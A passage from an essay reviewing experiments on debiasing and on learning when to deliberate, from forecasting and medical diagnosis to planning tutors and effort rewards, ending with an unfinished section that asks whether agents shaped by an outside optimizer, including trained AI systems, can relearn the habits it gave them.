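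The abstract and *Rewiring decision-making* (2024), an article for general readers by the same researchers, both describe trained students as 29% less likely to make the worse choice, which was to race. But 72.2% of untrained students and 58.8% of trained students chose to race, a relative reduction of 19%. Korteling and colleagues mistook this 19% for the share of participants who improved. The odds of racing fell by 45%, so a change in odds does not explain the 29% either. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the net improvement was 13 students in every 100.

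Sellier and colleagues report that trained students wrote down fewer reasons for racing, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07 for untrained students. They did not give significantly more reasons against racing, and they made no more use of temperature in their arguments. The game seems to have made the case for racing less persuasive without helping students find the decisive evidence. However, people may write down reasons they thought of only after deciding.

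Greater caution could have produced much the same result. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, whichever option they chose. Adjusting for confidence barely changed the effect of training, but a confident person can still dislike risk. To rule out caution, the researchers would also have needed a case in which racing was the better choice.

### Assignment by timetable

Students chose their sessions rather than being randomly assigned, so those who played the game before the case may already have been keener or better organised. On three bat-and-ball-type problems, trained students averaged 2.44 correct answers and untrained students 2.18. The game may have made students more reflective, or more reflective students may have signed up earlier. But neither this score nor university grades predicted who chose to race.

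As a further check, Sellier and colleagues compared only students who played shortly before the case with those who played shortly after it. These students had chosen similar dates, so they were probably more alike.

| Time between the game and the case | Students | Untrained students who raced | Trained students who raced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 290 | 72.2% | 58.8% |
| Up to three days | 94 | 72.7% | 48.0% |
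| Up to two days | 75 | 76.0% | 48.0% |
| Up to one day | 50 | 85.7% | 50.0% |

The difference grew in these narrower comparisons, but it should have shrunk if it were entirely due to keen students choosing early sessions. The estimates from the smallest groups are very imprecise, though all three differences were statistically significant.

The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Of the 57 students who had played 43 to 52 days before the case, 63.2% raced, compared with 56.8% of those who had played in the 11 days before it. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between these two groups, but they did not compare the 57 students with the untrained group. The gap between the 57 students and the untrained group is 9 percentage points, which could easily be chance, since a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.2.

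The untrained students are also a poor comparison for those 57. All the game sessions took place within 20 days, so any class that did the case more than 40 days after a session did it after all the sessions had ended. The only untrained students in such a class were those who had missed their session. The other 86 untrained students played the game after doing the case, so they must have come from other classes and perhaps from other degree programmes.

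The experiment therefore provides fairly good evidence that training can improve a decision a few days later without a reminder, which Kahneman doubted. It provides much less evidence about the following month. It was a single experiment that tested one decision, made in a classroom with no money at stake, and most trained students still got it wrong.

### Forecasts that turn out right or wrong

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. From 2011 to 2015, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, which also funded the debiasing games. Thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of political and economic events, such as a country leaving the eurozone by a certain date.

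*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) covers the tournament's first two years. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course on probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for common biases.

Tetlock calls the first of these habits taking the outside view. His example, which Yagoda repeats, is a wedding guest guessing how long the marriage will last. A guest who thinks only of the couple's devotion will be too optimistic. A guest who takes the outside view starts from the share of marriages that end in divorce, around 40%, and then considers what is special about this couple.

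In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang and colleagues (2016) analysed all four years. The course took less than an hour, but trained forecasters scored 6% to 11% better than untrained ones in each year's tournament, which lasted for months.

These are Brier scores, which measure how far a forecast was from what happened. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared error on "yes" plus the squared error on "no". Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that then happens gets 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2, and always saying 50% scores 0.5.

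A 10% improvement is modest. It would take a forecaster's score from 0.30 to 0.27, which is roughly the difference between always giving the true outcome a probability of 61% and always giving it 63%. But the gain is well worth an hour of reading, because it lasts for months and applies to subjects from elections to oil prices.

The gain is good evidence that people can apply general rules to questions that the lesson didn't cover. It is weaker evidence against Kahneman's objection, because the tournament gave the volunteers many cues to use those rules. Every question required a probability, and the volunteers knew that the organisers would score their answers. Without such cues, a minister who assumes that a war will be short may never estimate how likely that is.

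Trained and untrained forecasters also received their scores as feedback. Feedback alone therefore can't explain why the trained ones did better, though it may have helped them apply what they had learned. Chang and colleagues found that practice improved accuracy largely independently of the training. However, volunteers chose how much to take part, and those who practised most may have been the most interested in improving.

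Selection matters even more for the project's best-known result. Each year, the organisers put the most accurate 2% of forecasters in teams together and called them superforecasters. They continued to do very well, but this mostly shows that some people are better at forecasting than others and that good forecasters benefit from working together. It doesn't show that a course could turn an average person into a superforecaster. Even the ordinary volunteers needed a university degree and had to take about two hours of tests before joining.

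### Teaching medical students to doubt a diagnosis

A diagnosis resembles a forecast, but the doctor may never learn whether it was right, because a patient who doesn't come back may have recovered or gone to another hospital. Doctors also work quickly and see many conditions that look alike, so medical schools have a strong interest in teaching them to recognise their own biases.

Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tested a 90-minute seminar on diagnostic biases with 191 final-year students at McMaster University in Canada. During a four-week placement in emergency medicine, 145 students attended the seminar and the other 46 had the time for private study. The seminar covered two biases: the tendency to stop looking after finding a first problem, and availability bias, the tendency to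 choose a diagnosis because it comes to mind easily. Students practised on cases and learned cognitive forcing strategies, which are routines for stopping to check for a particular bias.

More than three weeks later, the end-of-placement exam included six cases that tested what the students had learned:

- Two cases had a second diagnosis to find, such as a dislocated finger joint as well as a broken bone in the hand. Among trained students, 52% looked for one, compared with 48% of untrained students.
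- Two cases looked like a common condition but were really a rarer one. For example, an inflamed lining around the heart can resemble a heart attack. In both groups, 45% of students found the correct diagnosis.
- Two cases had only one diagnosis. Even so, 64% of trained students and 77% of untrained students reported a second.

None of the differences was significant. Students reported a second diagnosis at least as often when there was none as when there was one. They needed to be able to tell whether a second diagnosis was present, and advice to keep looking would not have helped them do that.

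The study could have missed a moderate benefit. A curriculum change stopped Sherbino and colleagues from recruiting more controls, and with so few controls they could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more. Assignment was also not random, because they trained the first eight groups of students and used the next three as controls.

Other trials have had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins on bipolar disorder in children, in which mental health professionals who learned about biases made fewer errors on written cases. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* describes an experiment by Chew and colleagues, without full random assignment, in which final-year medical students did better after similar teaching. In both trials, researchers built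 the cases around common biases, which favours people who have just learned what to look for.

*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reported a trial that randomly assigned medical professionals from several countries to diagnose online cases with or without a tool that prompted them to check their thinking. According to Monash Health's *Cognitive Bias Scoping Review* (2020), the tool had no measurable effect on bias, although doctors who used it while thinking aloud seemed to reason better. Unlike the students in the seminar, these doctors had a reminder in front of them, so the lack of one can't explain the result.

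### Haste or missing knowledge

Researchers disagree about why doctors make these errors. Ginsburg (2025) argues in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for trainee emergency doctors, that medical errors come largely from faulty thinking. On this view, doctors usually know enough to make the right diagnosis but settle on the wrong one too soon. One much-cited investigation of 100 diagnostic errors attributed only about 3% to missing knowledge.

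But biases are hard to identify after the event. Laura Zwaan and colleagues asked experts to look for biases in descriptions of how a doctor had reached a diagnosis. The experts hardly agreed on which biases they saw, and they identified twice as many when they learned that the diagnosis was wrong, even though the doctor's reasoning was the same. Investigators who start from a list of known errors could easily make the same mistake and overestimate the role of bias.

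Experiments avoid this problem by creating the bias. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave 58 medical students 12 written cases, some with a striking but misleading detail. In one, a man with signs of liver cirrhosis mentions that he once had prostate cancer. When the detail came at the beginning, students' average score fell from 0.27 to 0.11 out of 1. They also read faster, at 0.44 seconds a word instead of 0.49. They seem to have made up their minds early and paid less attention to the rest.

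This evidence for haste has limits. A misleading detail at the end also lowered scores, to 0.17, without significantly affecting reading speed. The researchers had told everyone to work quickly because first impressions are often right, which may have encouraged the students to jump to conclusions. Al Essa and colleagues themselves stress missing knowledge as a reason people are susceptible to bias.

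Two experiments led by Silvia Mamede tested the role of knowledge more directly. In one, *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, De Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020), 91 trainee doctors at eight Brazilian hospitals studied either diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea or diseases that cause jaundice. They listed the symptoms and test results that would support or count against each disease, then compared their list with one by experts.

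A week later, the researchers tried to induce availability bias by making either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis come easily to mind. The trainees then diagnosed new cases that looked like these diseases but were something else.

| Cases | Trainees who had studied the relevant diseases | Trainees who had not |
|---|---|---|
| Resembled the disease brought to mind | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Resembled the other disease | 0.36 | 0.41 |

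The figures are average scores out of 1. Studying the relevant diseases made a significant difference only when a misleading diagnosis was fresh in the trainees' minds. This is a little surprising, since one might expect better knowledge to help with every case. Perhaps it helped trainees reject a tempting diagnosis more than it helped them find the right one.

In an editorial on the trial, *Approach to making the availability heuristic less available*, Redelmeier and Ng question whether the teaching removed the bias or only made it irrelevant by turning a hard diagnosis into an easier one. They also point out that a doctor who has learned to tell causes of jaundice apart may do no better with chest pain, so each group of diseases would need its own lesson. Trainees still got most of the cases wrong.

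In the other experiment, reported in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (2020), Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues measured how well 62 trainees in Rotterdam already knew the features that distinguish similar diseases, without teaching them anything. Each trainee then diagnosed four cases that resembled diseases they had just seen. The less knowledgeable half wrongly gave one of those recent diagnoses an average of 0.97 times across the four cases, compared with 0.35 times for the more knowledgeable half.

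Both halves spent about 79 seconds on each of these cases, so the better-informed trainees did not succeed by thinking longer. Both also took about four seconds longer on average when a similar disease was fresh in their minds. They may have sensed that something was wrong, but only those with enough knowledge could do much about it. However, the study compared existing groups, so the more knowledgeable trainees may have had other advantages.

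The results resemble the example of the agent who lacks mindware. A doctor who doesn't know which symptom separates two diseases gains little from thinking longer, so a policy of doing so would only make patients wait. Teaching about bias could help a doctor who knows the symptom but misses it by deciding too soon. However, most trials have tested this teaching on students, who are more likely to lack the knowledge.

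Franiatte, De Neys and Boissin (2026) argue in *Can we train better medical intuition?* that short lessons can improve people's first answers. This would suit hospitals, where time is short, because staff could be both faster and more accurate. The paper reviews earlier training studies, and its abstract mentions no new trial with doctors or nurses. In those earlier studies, the lessons hardly carried over to other types of problem. A lesson on base rates might help a doctor interpret a positive test for a rare disease, but it would not teach the symptoms of that disease.

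Repeated practice with feedback may be more promising because it can improve both knowledge and judgment. *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback* followed 1,066 students at five North American medical schools as they diagnosed up to 20 simulated patients each. The students got better at justifying their diagnoses and choosing tests. The study had no randomly assigned comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from their other classes.

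All these trials used written or simulated cases. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* notes that research on how doctors think has mainly used such cases, and that experts still call for systematic feedback on doctors' real diagnoses. The effect of debiasing training on actual patients is therefore largely unknown.

### Changing the situation instead

Kahneman advised relying less on individuals. He told Yagoda that other people notice our errors more easily than we do, and that organisations can require procedures such as checklists. Another such procedure is the premortem, devised by the psychologist Gary Klein. A team imagines that its project has failed badly, and each member writes down how it happened. This is a form of considering the opposite, but team members don't have to remember to do it because it is on the meeting's agenda.

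Choice architecture goes further by redesigning the decision so that people choose well without having to think more. With automatic pension enrolment, for example, someone who never gets round to thinking about retirement still saves for it, so the same habit of not thinking ahead does less harm.

Choice architecture can also help with impatience. Hal Hershfield and colleagues showed students a virtual-reality image of themselves at age 70, then asked what they would do with an unexpected $1,000. Those who saw the image said they would put an average of $172 into a retirement account, compared with $80 for students who had not seen it. The students did not have to learn anything about impatience. However, the money was imaginary, and the researchers asked the question immediately after showing the image.

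Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, reviewed 100 experiments on reducing bias. Of these, 62 changed the choice itself, 32 used training, warnings or feedback to change how people thought, and 6 did both. Researchers had tested 22 of the 62 changes to choices in real settings, but only 5 of the 32 attempts to change thinking. Both approaches worked against many kinds of bias, but none of the experiments compared them directly, so this evidence doesn't show which works better.

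They also make different demands on the person who decides:

| Method | What others have to do first | What the person has to do when deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the rule and provide practice | Notice that the rule applies, remember it and use it |
| Checklist or premortem | Work out which questions to ask | Stop and answer them seriously |
| Decision aid, such as a list of possible diagnoses | Collect the relevant knowledge | Consult it and judge which option fits |
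| Default | Work out which option is best | Nothing, unless they want a different option |

A checklist can remind people to stop and think, but the reminder has to lead to something useful. Shimizu and colleagues (2013) compared two checklists for diagnosis. One contained general questions about bias, such as whether the person had considered the flaws of intuitive thinking, and brought no significant benefit. The other listed diagnoses that could explain the patient's symptoms, and it improved accuracy. This second list supplied some of the missing knowledge as well as the reminder.

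Defaults require the least effort from the person choosing, but whoever sets them has to know the best option in advance. An employer can be fairly sure that most staff should save for retirement, but nobody could have set a sensible default for the racing team without first comparing the two graphs, and anyone who had done that would already have made the decision. A default also helps only with the decision it was set for, so a good pension default doesn't help an employee choose a mortgage.

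Fasolo and colleagues therefore suggest using training for unfamiliar and complicated decisions, and choice architecture for routine ones where the best option is known. This is a proposal for future research, not yet a finding. They add that people may resent a default if they distrust the motives of whoever chose it. They also suggest training the people who design the choices, because a designer with a biased view of the best option would pass the error on to everyone who accepts the default.

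## Experiments on learning when to think

The researchers who ran the motor-racing case in Paris had to infer how students thought from their decisions and written reasons. Other experiments record the thinking itself, or a choice that stands in for it, by tracking which information people look up, when they stop looking, or whether they pick the harder of two tasks. Experimenters then change the feedback or rewards to see whether these habits change. These experiments are therefore the most direct tests of whether people can relearn a deliberation policy. Their main weakness is that the tasks are artificial, and mouse clicks are only a rough measure of thinking.

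### Estimating what thinking is worth

Since people can't calculate the exact value of computation before each decision, they might learn to estimate it roughly from experience. *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) proposes that people learn to predict how well each of their strategies will work on a given problem, then choose the one that best balances those benefits against the time and effort it takes. Someone who has often found mistakes in restaurant bills for large groups, but never in the bill for a single coffee, will learn to add up the large bills and pay for the coffee without checking.

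In older theories, people learn which strategy has worked best so far, so the same diner would end up checking either most bills or hardly any. Lieder and Griffiths (2015) conclude in *When to use which heuristic* that these theories can explain how people adapt when all problems are of one type. Their own theory can also explain how people switch strategies from one problem to the next.

The idea comes from computer science, where the fastest way to sort a list depends on the list. A method that is quick when the items are nearly in order can be very slow when they are jumbled. In *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection*, Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues (2014) derived a way to choose between sorting methods that outperformed existing ways of choosing, and applied the same theory to how people choose strategies.

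If this account is right, people may inherit a way of learning when to think, along with some starting estimates of how useful thinking is, and experience can change those estimates. But everyday life often gives poor feedback. A diner who never checks a bill never finds out what checking would reveal, so an estimate that is too low can last for decades. An estimate that is too high is easier to correct, because the diner keeps checking and finding nothing.

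### Carrying an estimate to the wrong place

A person who has learned that thinking pays in one situation has to decide which other situations are similar enough for the lesson to apply. In one model, the person gives each feature of a situation a weight and adds up the weights:

estimated value of thinking = (sum of the weights of the features present) − (cost of thinking)

Suppose checking an invoice takes 20 cents' worth of an office clerk's time. Checking an invoice from a new supplier saves 30 cents on average, and so does checking one with a handwritten total. The clerk learns both facts and gives each feature a weight of 30. Then some invoices arrive with both features. An accountant already checks all of these, so the clerk's check saves nothing.

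| Invoice | Real saving from a check | Clerk's estimate of the saving | Real value after the cost | Estimated value after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier | 30 cents | 30 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Handwritten total | 30 cents | 30 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Both | 0 cents | 60 cents | −20 cents | 40 cents |

The clerk is most eager to check the invoices where checking is useless. The clerk will learn from experience that 60 cents is too high, but can't tell which feature caused the error and so lowers both weights. Once a weight falls below 20, the clerk stops checking invoices that do need it. No pair of weights works for all three cases, because each weight would have to be above 20 and their sum below 20, so the clerk has to learn a separate weight for the combination.

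In *Learning to Overexert Cognitive Control in a Stroop Task*, Bustamante, Lieder and colleagues (2021) tested whether people make this mistake. In a Stroop task, people see the name of a colour in coloured letters, such as "red" in green. Reading the word is almost automatic, but naming the colour of the letters takes effort because people have to ignore the word.

Carrying over what one has learned about such stimuli is often useful. *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control* describes an experiment by Bugg and colleagues in which people learned to concentrate harder when they saw a feature that usually signalled a conflict between the word and the colour.

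Bustamante and colleagues taught participants a lesson that later became misleading. On each trial, the 30 participants could either name the colour or read the word, but only one of the two earned points. Over 320 trials, they learned by trial and error that certain colours and certain words meant that naming the colour would earn points. The researchers then showed them new combinations. When two of these cues appeared together, reading the word, the easier task, earned points instead.

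Participants often chose the harder task even though reading the word paid more. Judging by the reported coefficient, the odds of this choice were nearly twice as high for the misleading combinations as for stimuli where reading also paid more but whose colours and words had favoured neither task during training. Participants improved over 40 misleading trials, but the mistake persisted to the end. People's usual tendency to avoid mental effort can't explain it, because they were doing extra work for less money.

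A second result is harder to interpret. The researchers divided participants into three groups of ten and varied how often each group saw single-cue stimuli in the second phase. The more often people saw these, the more often they wrongly named the colour when both cues appeared. But this error increased about as much for the comparison stimuli, which shared no colour or word with the single-cue ones. People therefore seem to have come to expect in general that the harder task would be rewarded, even though it was rewarded on exactly half the trials in every group. Bustamante and colleagues suggest that people learn the general value of effort faster than its value for particular cues.

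Participants may also have learned only which task each cue called for, and nothing about effort. The researchers' model fitted the results much better than one in which people link colours and words to particular keys, but that comparison doesn't test whether people link cues to tasks. A reverse experiment would help, in which two cues that each signalled the easy task meant, when shown together, that the harder task was rewarded. If people then made too little effort, their mistakes would be closer to the errors that debiasing is meant to correct.

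The bat-and-ball error could arise in this way. Suppose a person's first answer to short questions with small, round numbers is right 95% of the time. If a correct answer is worth $1, checking can add at most 5 cents on average. Checking costs 20 cents, so the person learns not to do it. The bat-and-ball problem is also short, with small, round numbers, so the person assigns the same low value to checking it. A person could thus acquire the kind of policy that Thorstad defends, which is reasonable overall but fails on trick questions.

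### A tutor that comments on planning

If people learn the value of thinking from poor feedback, better feedback might help them decide when to think. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, built software that gives feedback on each step of a person's planning as well as on the final decision.

Participants had to move a spider three steps from the centre of a web to its edge. Each location added or subtracted some virtual money, but participants could see the amount only if they paid $1 to click on the location. The amounts were up to $4 at the first step, $8 at the second and $48 at the third. The best strategy is therefore to look at the end locations first and, if one shows +$48, to go there without checking the locations on the way.

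The clicks make a person's policy visible, including where they look first and when they stop. For every possible state of knowledge, the researchers calculated the long-run value of each further click and of stopping. The cost of a mistake was the difference between the best option and the one the person chose:

loss = (value of the best next step) − (value of the chosen step)

After a mistake, participants had to wait two seconds plus a time proportional to the loss. Someone who moved the spider without looking at anything had to wait 42 seconds. The software also highlighted the locations that would have been worth clicking, or displayed a message that it was time to stop.

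In the first experiment, 50 people practised with this feedback on ten webs. Another 50 got feedback only on their first move, such as being told they should have gone left, and 51 got none. Everyone then played 20 webs without feedback. Later experiments used new participants and other tests. In the table, 0 is the score for choosing a path at random, and 100 is the score for the best strategy or a close approximation to it.

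| Test | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, straight after practice | 94 | 74 | 77 |
| Five-step flight planning, straight after practice | 75 | 57 | 58 |
| Five-step flight planning, a day later | 81 | 49 | 58 |
| Web with equally large amounts at every step (practice and test) | 77 | 63 | 59 |
| Road trip, straight after practice | 52 | 49 | 44 |

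Feedback on moves was no better than practice alone, probably because the amounts changed every time. Learning that left was the right direction on one web did not help on the next. Feedback on planning taught something that still applied when the amounts changed. People who received it looked at an end location first on 98% of test trials, compared with about 65% in the other groups, and this change accounted for the whole improvement in their scores. Callaway and colleagues conclude that these people made better decisions without having to think harder.

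The benefit was still there a day later on a longer problem with a different story, although participants first read a reminder of how the game worked. A day is a short delay compared with the two or three months in the studies of debiasing games.

The road trip was a more demanding test. Participants played a travel agent who had to find a cheap route to any city with an airport. Looking up a hotel's price took four seconds and cost $1. Hotels in airport cities ranged from $100 to $380, while the others all cost between $130 and $145, so it made sense to check the airport cities first. People who had received feedback on their planning did this on 46% of trials, compared with 39% in both of the other practice groups.

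Their scores were slightly better than those of people who had practised without feedback (d = 0.18), but not significantly better than those of people who had received feedback on their moves. Before the test, the researchers had asked everyone to describe how the lesson of the spider game could help them plan a road trip. That is a strong hint, so even this small gain doesn't count as far transfer. Callaway and colleagues say the effect would probably be smaller outside the laboratory.

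Another of their experiments revealed a more basic problem, which was that people kept using the strategy in a new environment where it was not especially effective. They had learned a good way to plan but not how to recognise when it was useful. The researchers think this needs to be solved before anyone uses such tutors in real life.

The web with equally large amounts at every step had no simple rule to learn. The best strategy involved following up promising paths and deciding at each point whether to continue. Feedback raised the use of a similarly sophisticated strategy from 0.6% to 16.8%, and scores improved even though most people never mastered that strategy.

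It isn't clear which part of the feedback people learn from. In an experiment with 417 participants, delays and advice together raised scores from 76, the score without feedback, to 88. Neither had a significant effect alone. People who had only the delays scored 78, although Callaway and colleagues call the delays especially critical. *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?* (2023) notes that earlier studies of how people learn to plan reached inconsistent and even contradictory conclusions.

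Giving feedback on the real decision is one way to avoid the problem of transfer. Callaway and colleagues describe an app that responds when people leave their chosen work for a distracting website. They also suggest software that would give recruiters feedback on which facts about an applicant they look at first, such as gender or qualifications. A recruiter trained this way wouldn't have to apply a lesson from a game about a spider to hiring, but might still need the software to keep the habit.

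### Making effort more attractive

People can know that a problem deserves more thought and still not want to think about it. In the earlier example, the inherited policy set the cost of a thought at 40 cents when the true cost was 20. Training might lower the 40-cent figure by making effort itself more rewarding.

The idea of learned industriousness began with research on rats and children. According to *The pleasure of effort*, they worked harder and persisted longer on a later task if they had earned rewards for a hard task rather than an easy one. The proposed explanation is that effort becomes attractive because rewards have often followed it.

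*Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (Clay, Mlynski and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 121 students in Germany. The students watched a series of letters and pressed a key whenever a letter matched the one shown one, two or three places earlier. In one group, the pay for each round depended on its difficulty and on how hard the student was trying, which the researchers estimated from heartbeat timing. The other group received random amounts from the same range.

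The students then did sums, choosing from five levels of difficulty. They knew they would receive no money or feedback. Those who had earned money for effort chose an average level of 3.10, compared with 2.87 for the others. The difference was significant after the researchers adjusted for how good students thought they were at maths (p = 0.029), but not quite significant without that adjustment (p = 0.055).

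Five online experiments with 1,457 people used a simpler version, in which pay depended only on difficulty. Only two had a significant effect, but all five together showed a small and fairly reliable effect (d = 0.22). People in the rewarded groups did as well as the others at each level of difficulty, so they weren't choosing hard sums and giving up on them.

The effect may not have lasted long. Participants did the sums right after about 15 minutes of training, and Clay and colleagues acknowledge that people might have briefly kept choosing whatever had just paid best out of habit. The test also differs from situations where people make errors of judgment. Someone who chooses a harder sum knows it will take effort, while someone who answers "10 cents" may not realise there is anything more to do.

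Clay and colleagues suggest that people may not be born with a general dislike of effort. Schools and employers mostly reward success, and people fail more often at hard tasks, so they might learn to associate effort with failure. In that case, the dislike of hard thinking would be learned rather than inherited. But the experiments can't establish this, because people can also learn to like things they are born disliking. Many adults enjoy coffee, for example, although babies reject bitter tastes.

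Other evidence is weaker. Lin and colleagues (2024) also rewarded adults for effort. According to Brooker and Lo Iacono (2025) in *A Comment on "An Experimental Manipulation of the Value of Effort"*, Lin's team found only limited evidence that participants kept choosing harder tasks after the rewards stopped, and mixed evidence that they did so on an unrelated task that had never been rewarded. Brooker and Lo Iacono reanalysed the same data and got the same results, which rules out a mistake in the analysis but doesn't add a second experiment.

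People can also come to value effort more without working harder. In *Breaking Procrastination Down* (2026), feedback on completed parts of a task made effort feel more rewarding, but participants did not report working harder. Practice without such rewards may do even less. In *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value* (2026), two months of intense exercise did not reliably change how much students valued physical effort, though mental effort might respond differently.

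Training could also make people too willing to think. If thinking about a problem improves the answer by 10 cents but really costs 20 cents, a person who feels a cost of only 5 cents will think about it and lose 10 cents each time. Otto (2026) reviews several theories of why mental effort feels unpleasant. If the feeling partly reflects a real loss, such as giving up other things a person could be doing, training should not try to remove it completely.

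### Deciding on too little evidence

Doctors have tried to change a similar habit in people with psychosis, a condition that can involve delusions and hallucinations. Some people with delusions make up their minds on very little evidence, which researchers call jumping to conclusions.

The usual test uses two jars of beads. One jar might contain 85% red beads and 15% blue, and the other the reverse. The experimenter draws beads from one jar, and the participant can ask for as many as they want before saying which jar the beads came from. Researchers usually count a decision after one or two beads as jumping to conclusions.

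If both jars were equally likely at the start, then after one red bead the mostly red jar has an 85% chance of being the right one. A second bead doesn't help on its own. If it is also red, the person gives the same answer as before, and if it is blue, the two jars are equally likely, so the overall chance of being right is still 85%. But someone who draws three beads and follows the majority will be right 94% of the time. A person who considers only the next bead has no reason to ask for it, just as the official in the tornado example never runs a first simulation.

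Metacognitive training for psychosis tries to make people more aware of their thinking habits. According to *Evidence-based psychosocial interventions in schizophrenia*, it combines information about the condition with exercises on cognitive biases and strategies for avoiding them. Moritz, Menon and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive training for psychosis (MCT)*, write that the programme began about two decades earlier and later emphasized people's confidence in their decisions more, which could affect how much they think.

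*Immediate and Sustained Outcomes and Moderators Associated With Metacognitive Training for Psychosis* (Penney, Sauvé and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 43 studies and combined the results of 40 reports with 1,816 participants. The training was associated with fewer delusions and hallucinations, less cognitive bias, and better self-esteem and daily functioning.

These benefits matter to patients, but a reduction in delusions doesn't show that people now gather more evidence. They might feel better because they have met others with similar experiences or understand their condition. *Evidence-based psychosocial interventions in schizophrenia* describes a meta-analysis in which the effects on cognitive biases were smaller than those on delusions and functioning. If the training worked mainly by reducing the biases, one might expect the effects on biases to be larger, although an imprecise test of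 bias could understate a real change. The term "cognitive biases" also covers more than how much evidence people ask for.

The same review mentions another meta-analysis, which looked at how people judge their own beliefs. After training, people reflected more on their thinking, and they still did at follow-up. They also became less certain that they were right, but this improvement appeared only immediately after training. If confidence affects when people stop thinking, this part of the policy may return to what it was before training.

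A Hungarian trial measured symptoms and thinking separately. Fekete and colleagues randomly assigned 46 patients with schizophrenia to 16 weekly sessions of metacognitive training or to their usual treatment (*Efficacy of metacognitive training on symptom severity, neurocognition and social cognition*, 2022). *Cognitive Remediation as a Tool for Enhancing Treatment Dimensions of Schizophrenic Symptomatology* puts the difference in overall symptoms at about 14 points on a standard scale from 30 to 210, with a similar difference at follow-up six months later.

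The trial also measured jumping to conclusions, but the one improvement in basic cognitive abilities that Fekete and colleagues highlight is in visuospatial skills, such as judging shapes and positions. These skills have little to do with how much evidence a person wants before reaching a conclusion. The control group had no extra sessions, so contact with a therapist and other patients could explain some of the improvement in symptoms.

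### Which parts of the policy changed

A person who starts to think about a problem they used to answer at once may expect more from thinking, or may dislike the effort less. Suppose they expect thinking to earn them 30 cents but would give up 40 cents to avoid the effort. They will start to think if the expected gain rises to 45 cents, or if the amount they would give up falls to 25. The two changes affect other problems differently. If the person dislikes the effort less, they will also think about every other problem with an expected gain between 25 and 40 cents. If they expect more from thinking, the change will affect only problems with the features they have learned to associate with a larger gain.

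By this test, the experiments on rewarding effort come closest to making people less averse to effort, because participants chose harder work on a different, unrewarded task. The change was small, and nobody had to notice a tempting wrong answer. Participants could also have chosen harder work because they had come to believe that effort is generally rewarded.

The Stroop experiment changed the trigger, the cues that lead people to make an effort. A few hundred trials and modest payments were enough, which suggests that this part of the policy is quite easy to change. But people also responded to the cues where they no longer applied. Similarly, students rewarded for checking their work on trick questions might check every question that looks like one.

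The planning tutor most clearly changed what people thought about first. Its feedback also covered when to stop, but the better choice of first click was enough to explain the gain in scores. This change may have been so large because people can make it without spending more time or effort.

There is less evidence about the amount of thinking. The bead task measures it directly, since people can ask for more beads before deciding, but the summaries of the psychosis research combine this measure with measures of other biases. A useful trial would report the number of beads separately and vary the mixture in the jars. If the jars are 99% one colour, a single bead is enough for almost anyone. If they are 60% one colour, even three beads leave a 35% chance of error. People who had learned when to think would ask for more beads with the 60% jars but not with the 99% jars.

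## What human retraining shows about other agents built by an outside optimizer

Natural selection is not the only process that shapes agents from outside. Developers train AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, so that those outputs score better. Some researchers use human evolution as a guide to what such training might produce. If people can overcome habits that evolution gave them, perhaps other agents can overcome habits that their training gave them. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

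1. Natural selection installed people's deliberation policies by a criterion of its own, reproductive success.
2. Training changes some of those policies.
3. So an agent can relearn a policy that an outer optimizer installed.
4. Other agents built by outer optimizers resemble people in the ways that make this possible.
5. So those agents can relearn their policies too.

### Whether training changed what selection installed

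Step 3 requires only that an agent can do this, so one clear case would establish it, provided that selection installed the same policy that training changed. The planning tutor greatly changed where people looked first in the spider game, but people don't inherit a way of playing that game. A general tendency to accept a first answer and avoid effort is more likely to be inherited, but there is less evidence that training changes it. Rewards for effort led people to choose slightly harder sums a few minutes later. The short lessons on trick problems did not measurably improve performance on other kinds of problem.

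Selection may also have installed less than step 1 assumes. Alex Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes can't directly make people afraid of death, because they would have to connect the fear to an idea of death that each brain learns, probably in a place the genome can't predict. Researchers have a similar problem when they try to find the concept of a tree inside a trained neural network. Genes can still affect a bias by affecting how people learn, so twin studies don't refute Turner. A reluctance to make an effort is easier to explain, because it doesn't depend on any particular idea.

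If people inherit only a way of learning when to think, along with some starting estimates, a course that changes those estimates uses the inherited system as it normally works. People would still be relearning a policy, but one that natural selection had built to change with experience. We could infer little from this about an agent whose optimizer had not allowed for such changes.

### Being retrained and retraining oneself

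In nearly all the experiments, researchers chose which error to correct, knew the right answer and gave people explanations or feedback. These experiments show that a teacher can retrain a person. People who retrain themselves have to notice the error, find a better method and be able to tell whether it works. A few cases from earlier experiments come closer to self-retraining.

| Case | Who identified the error | How the learner could find out what was right |
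|---|---|---|
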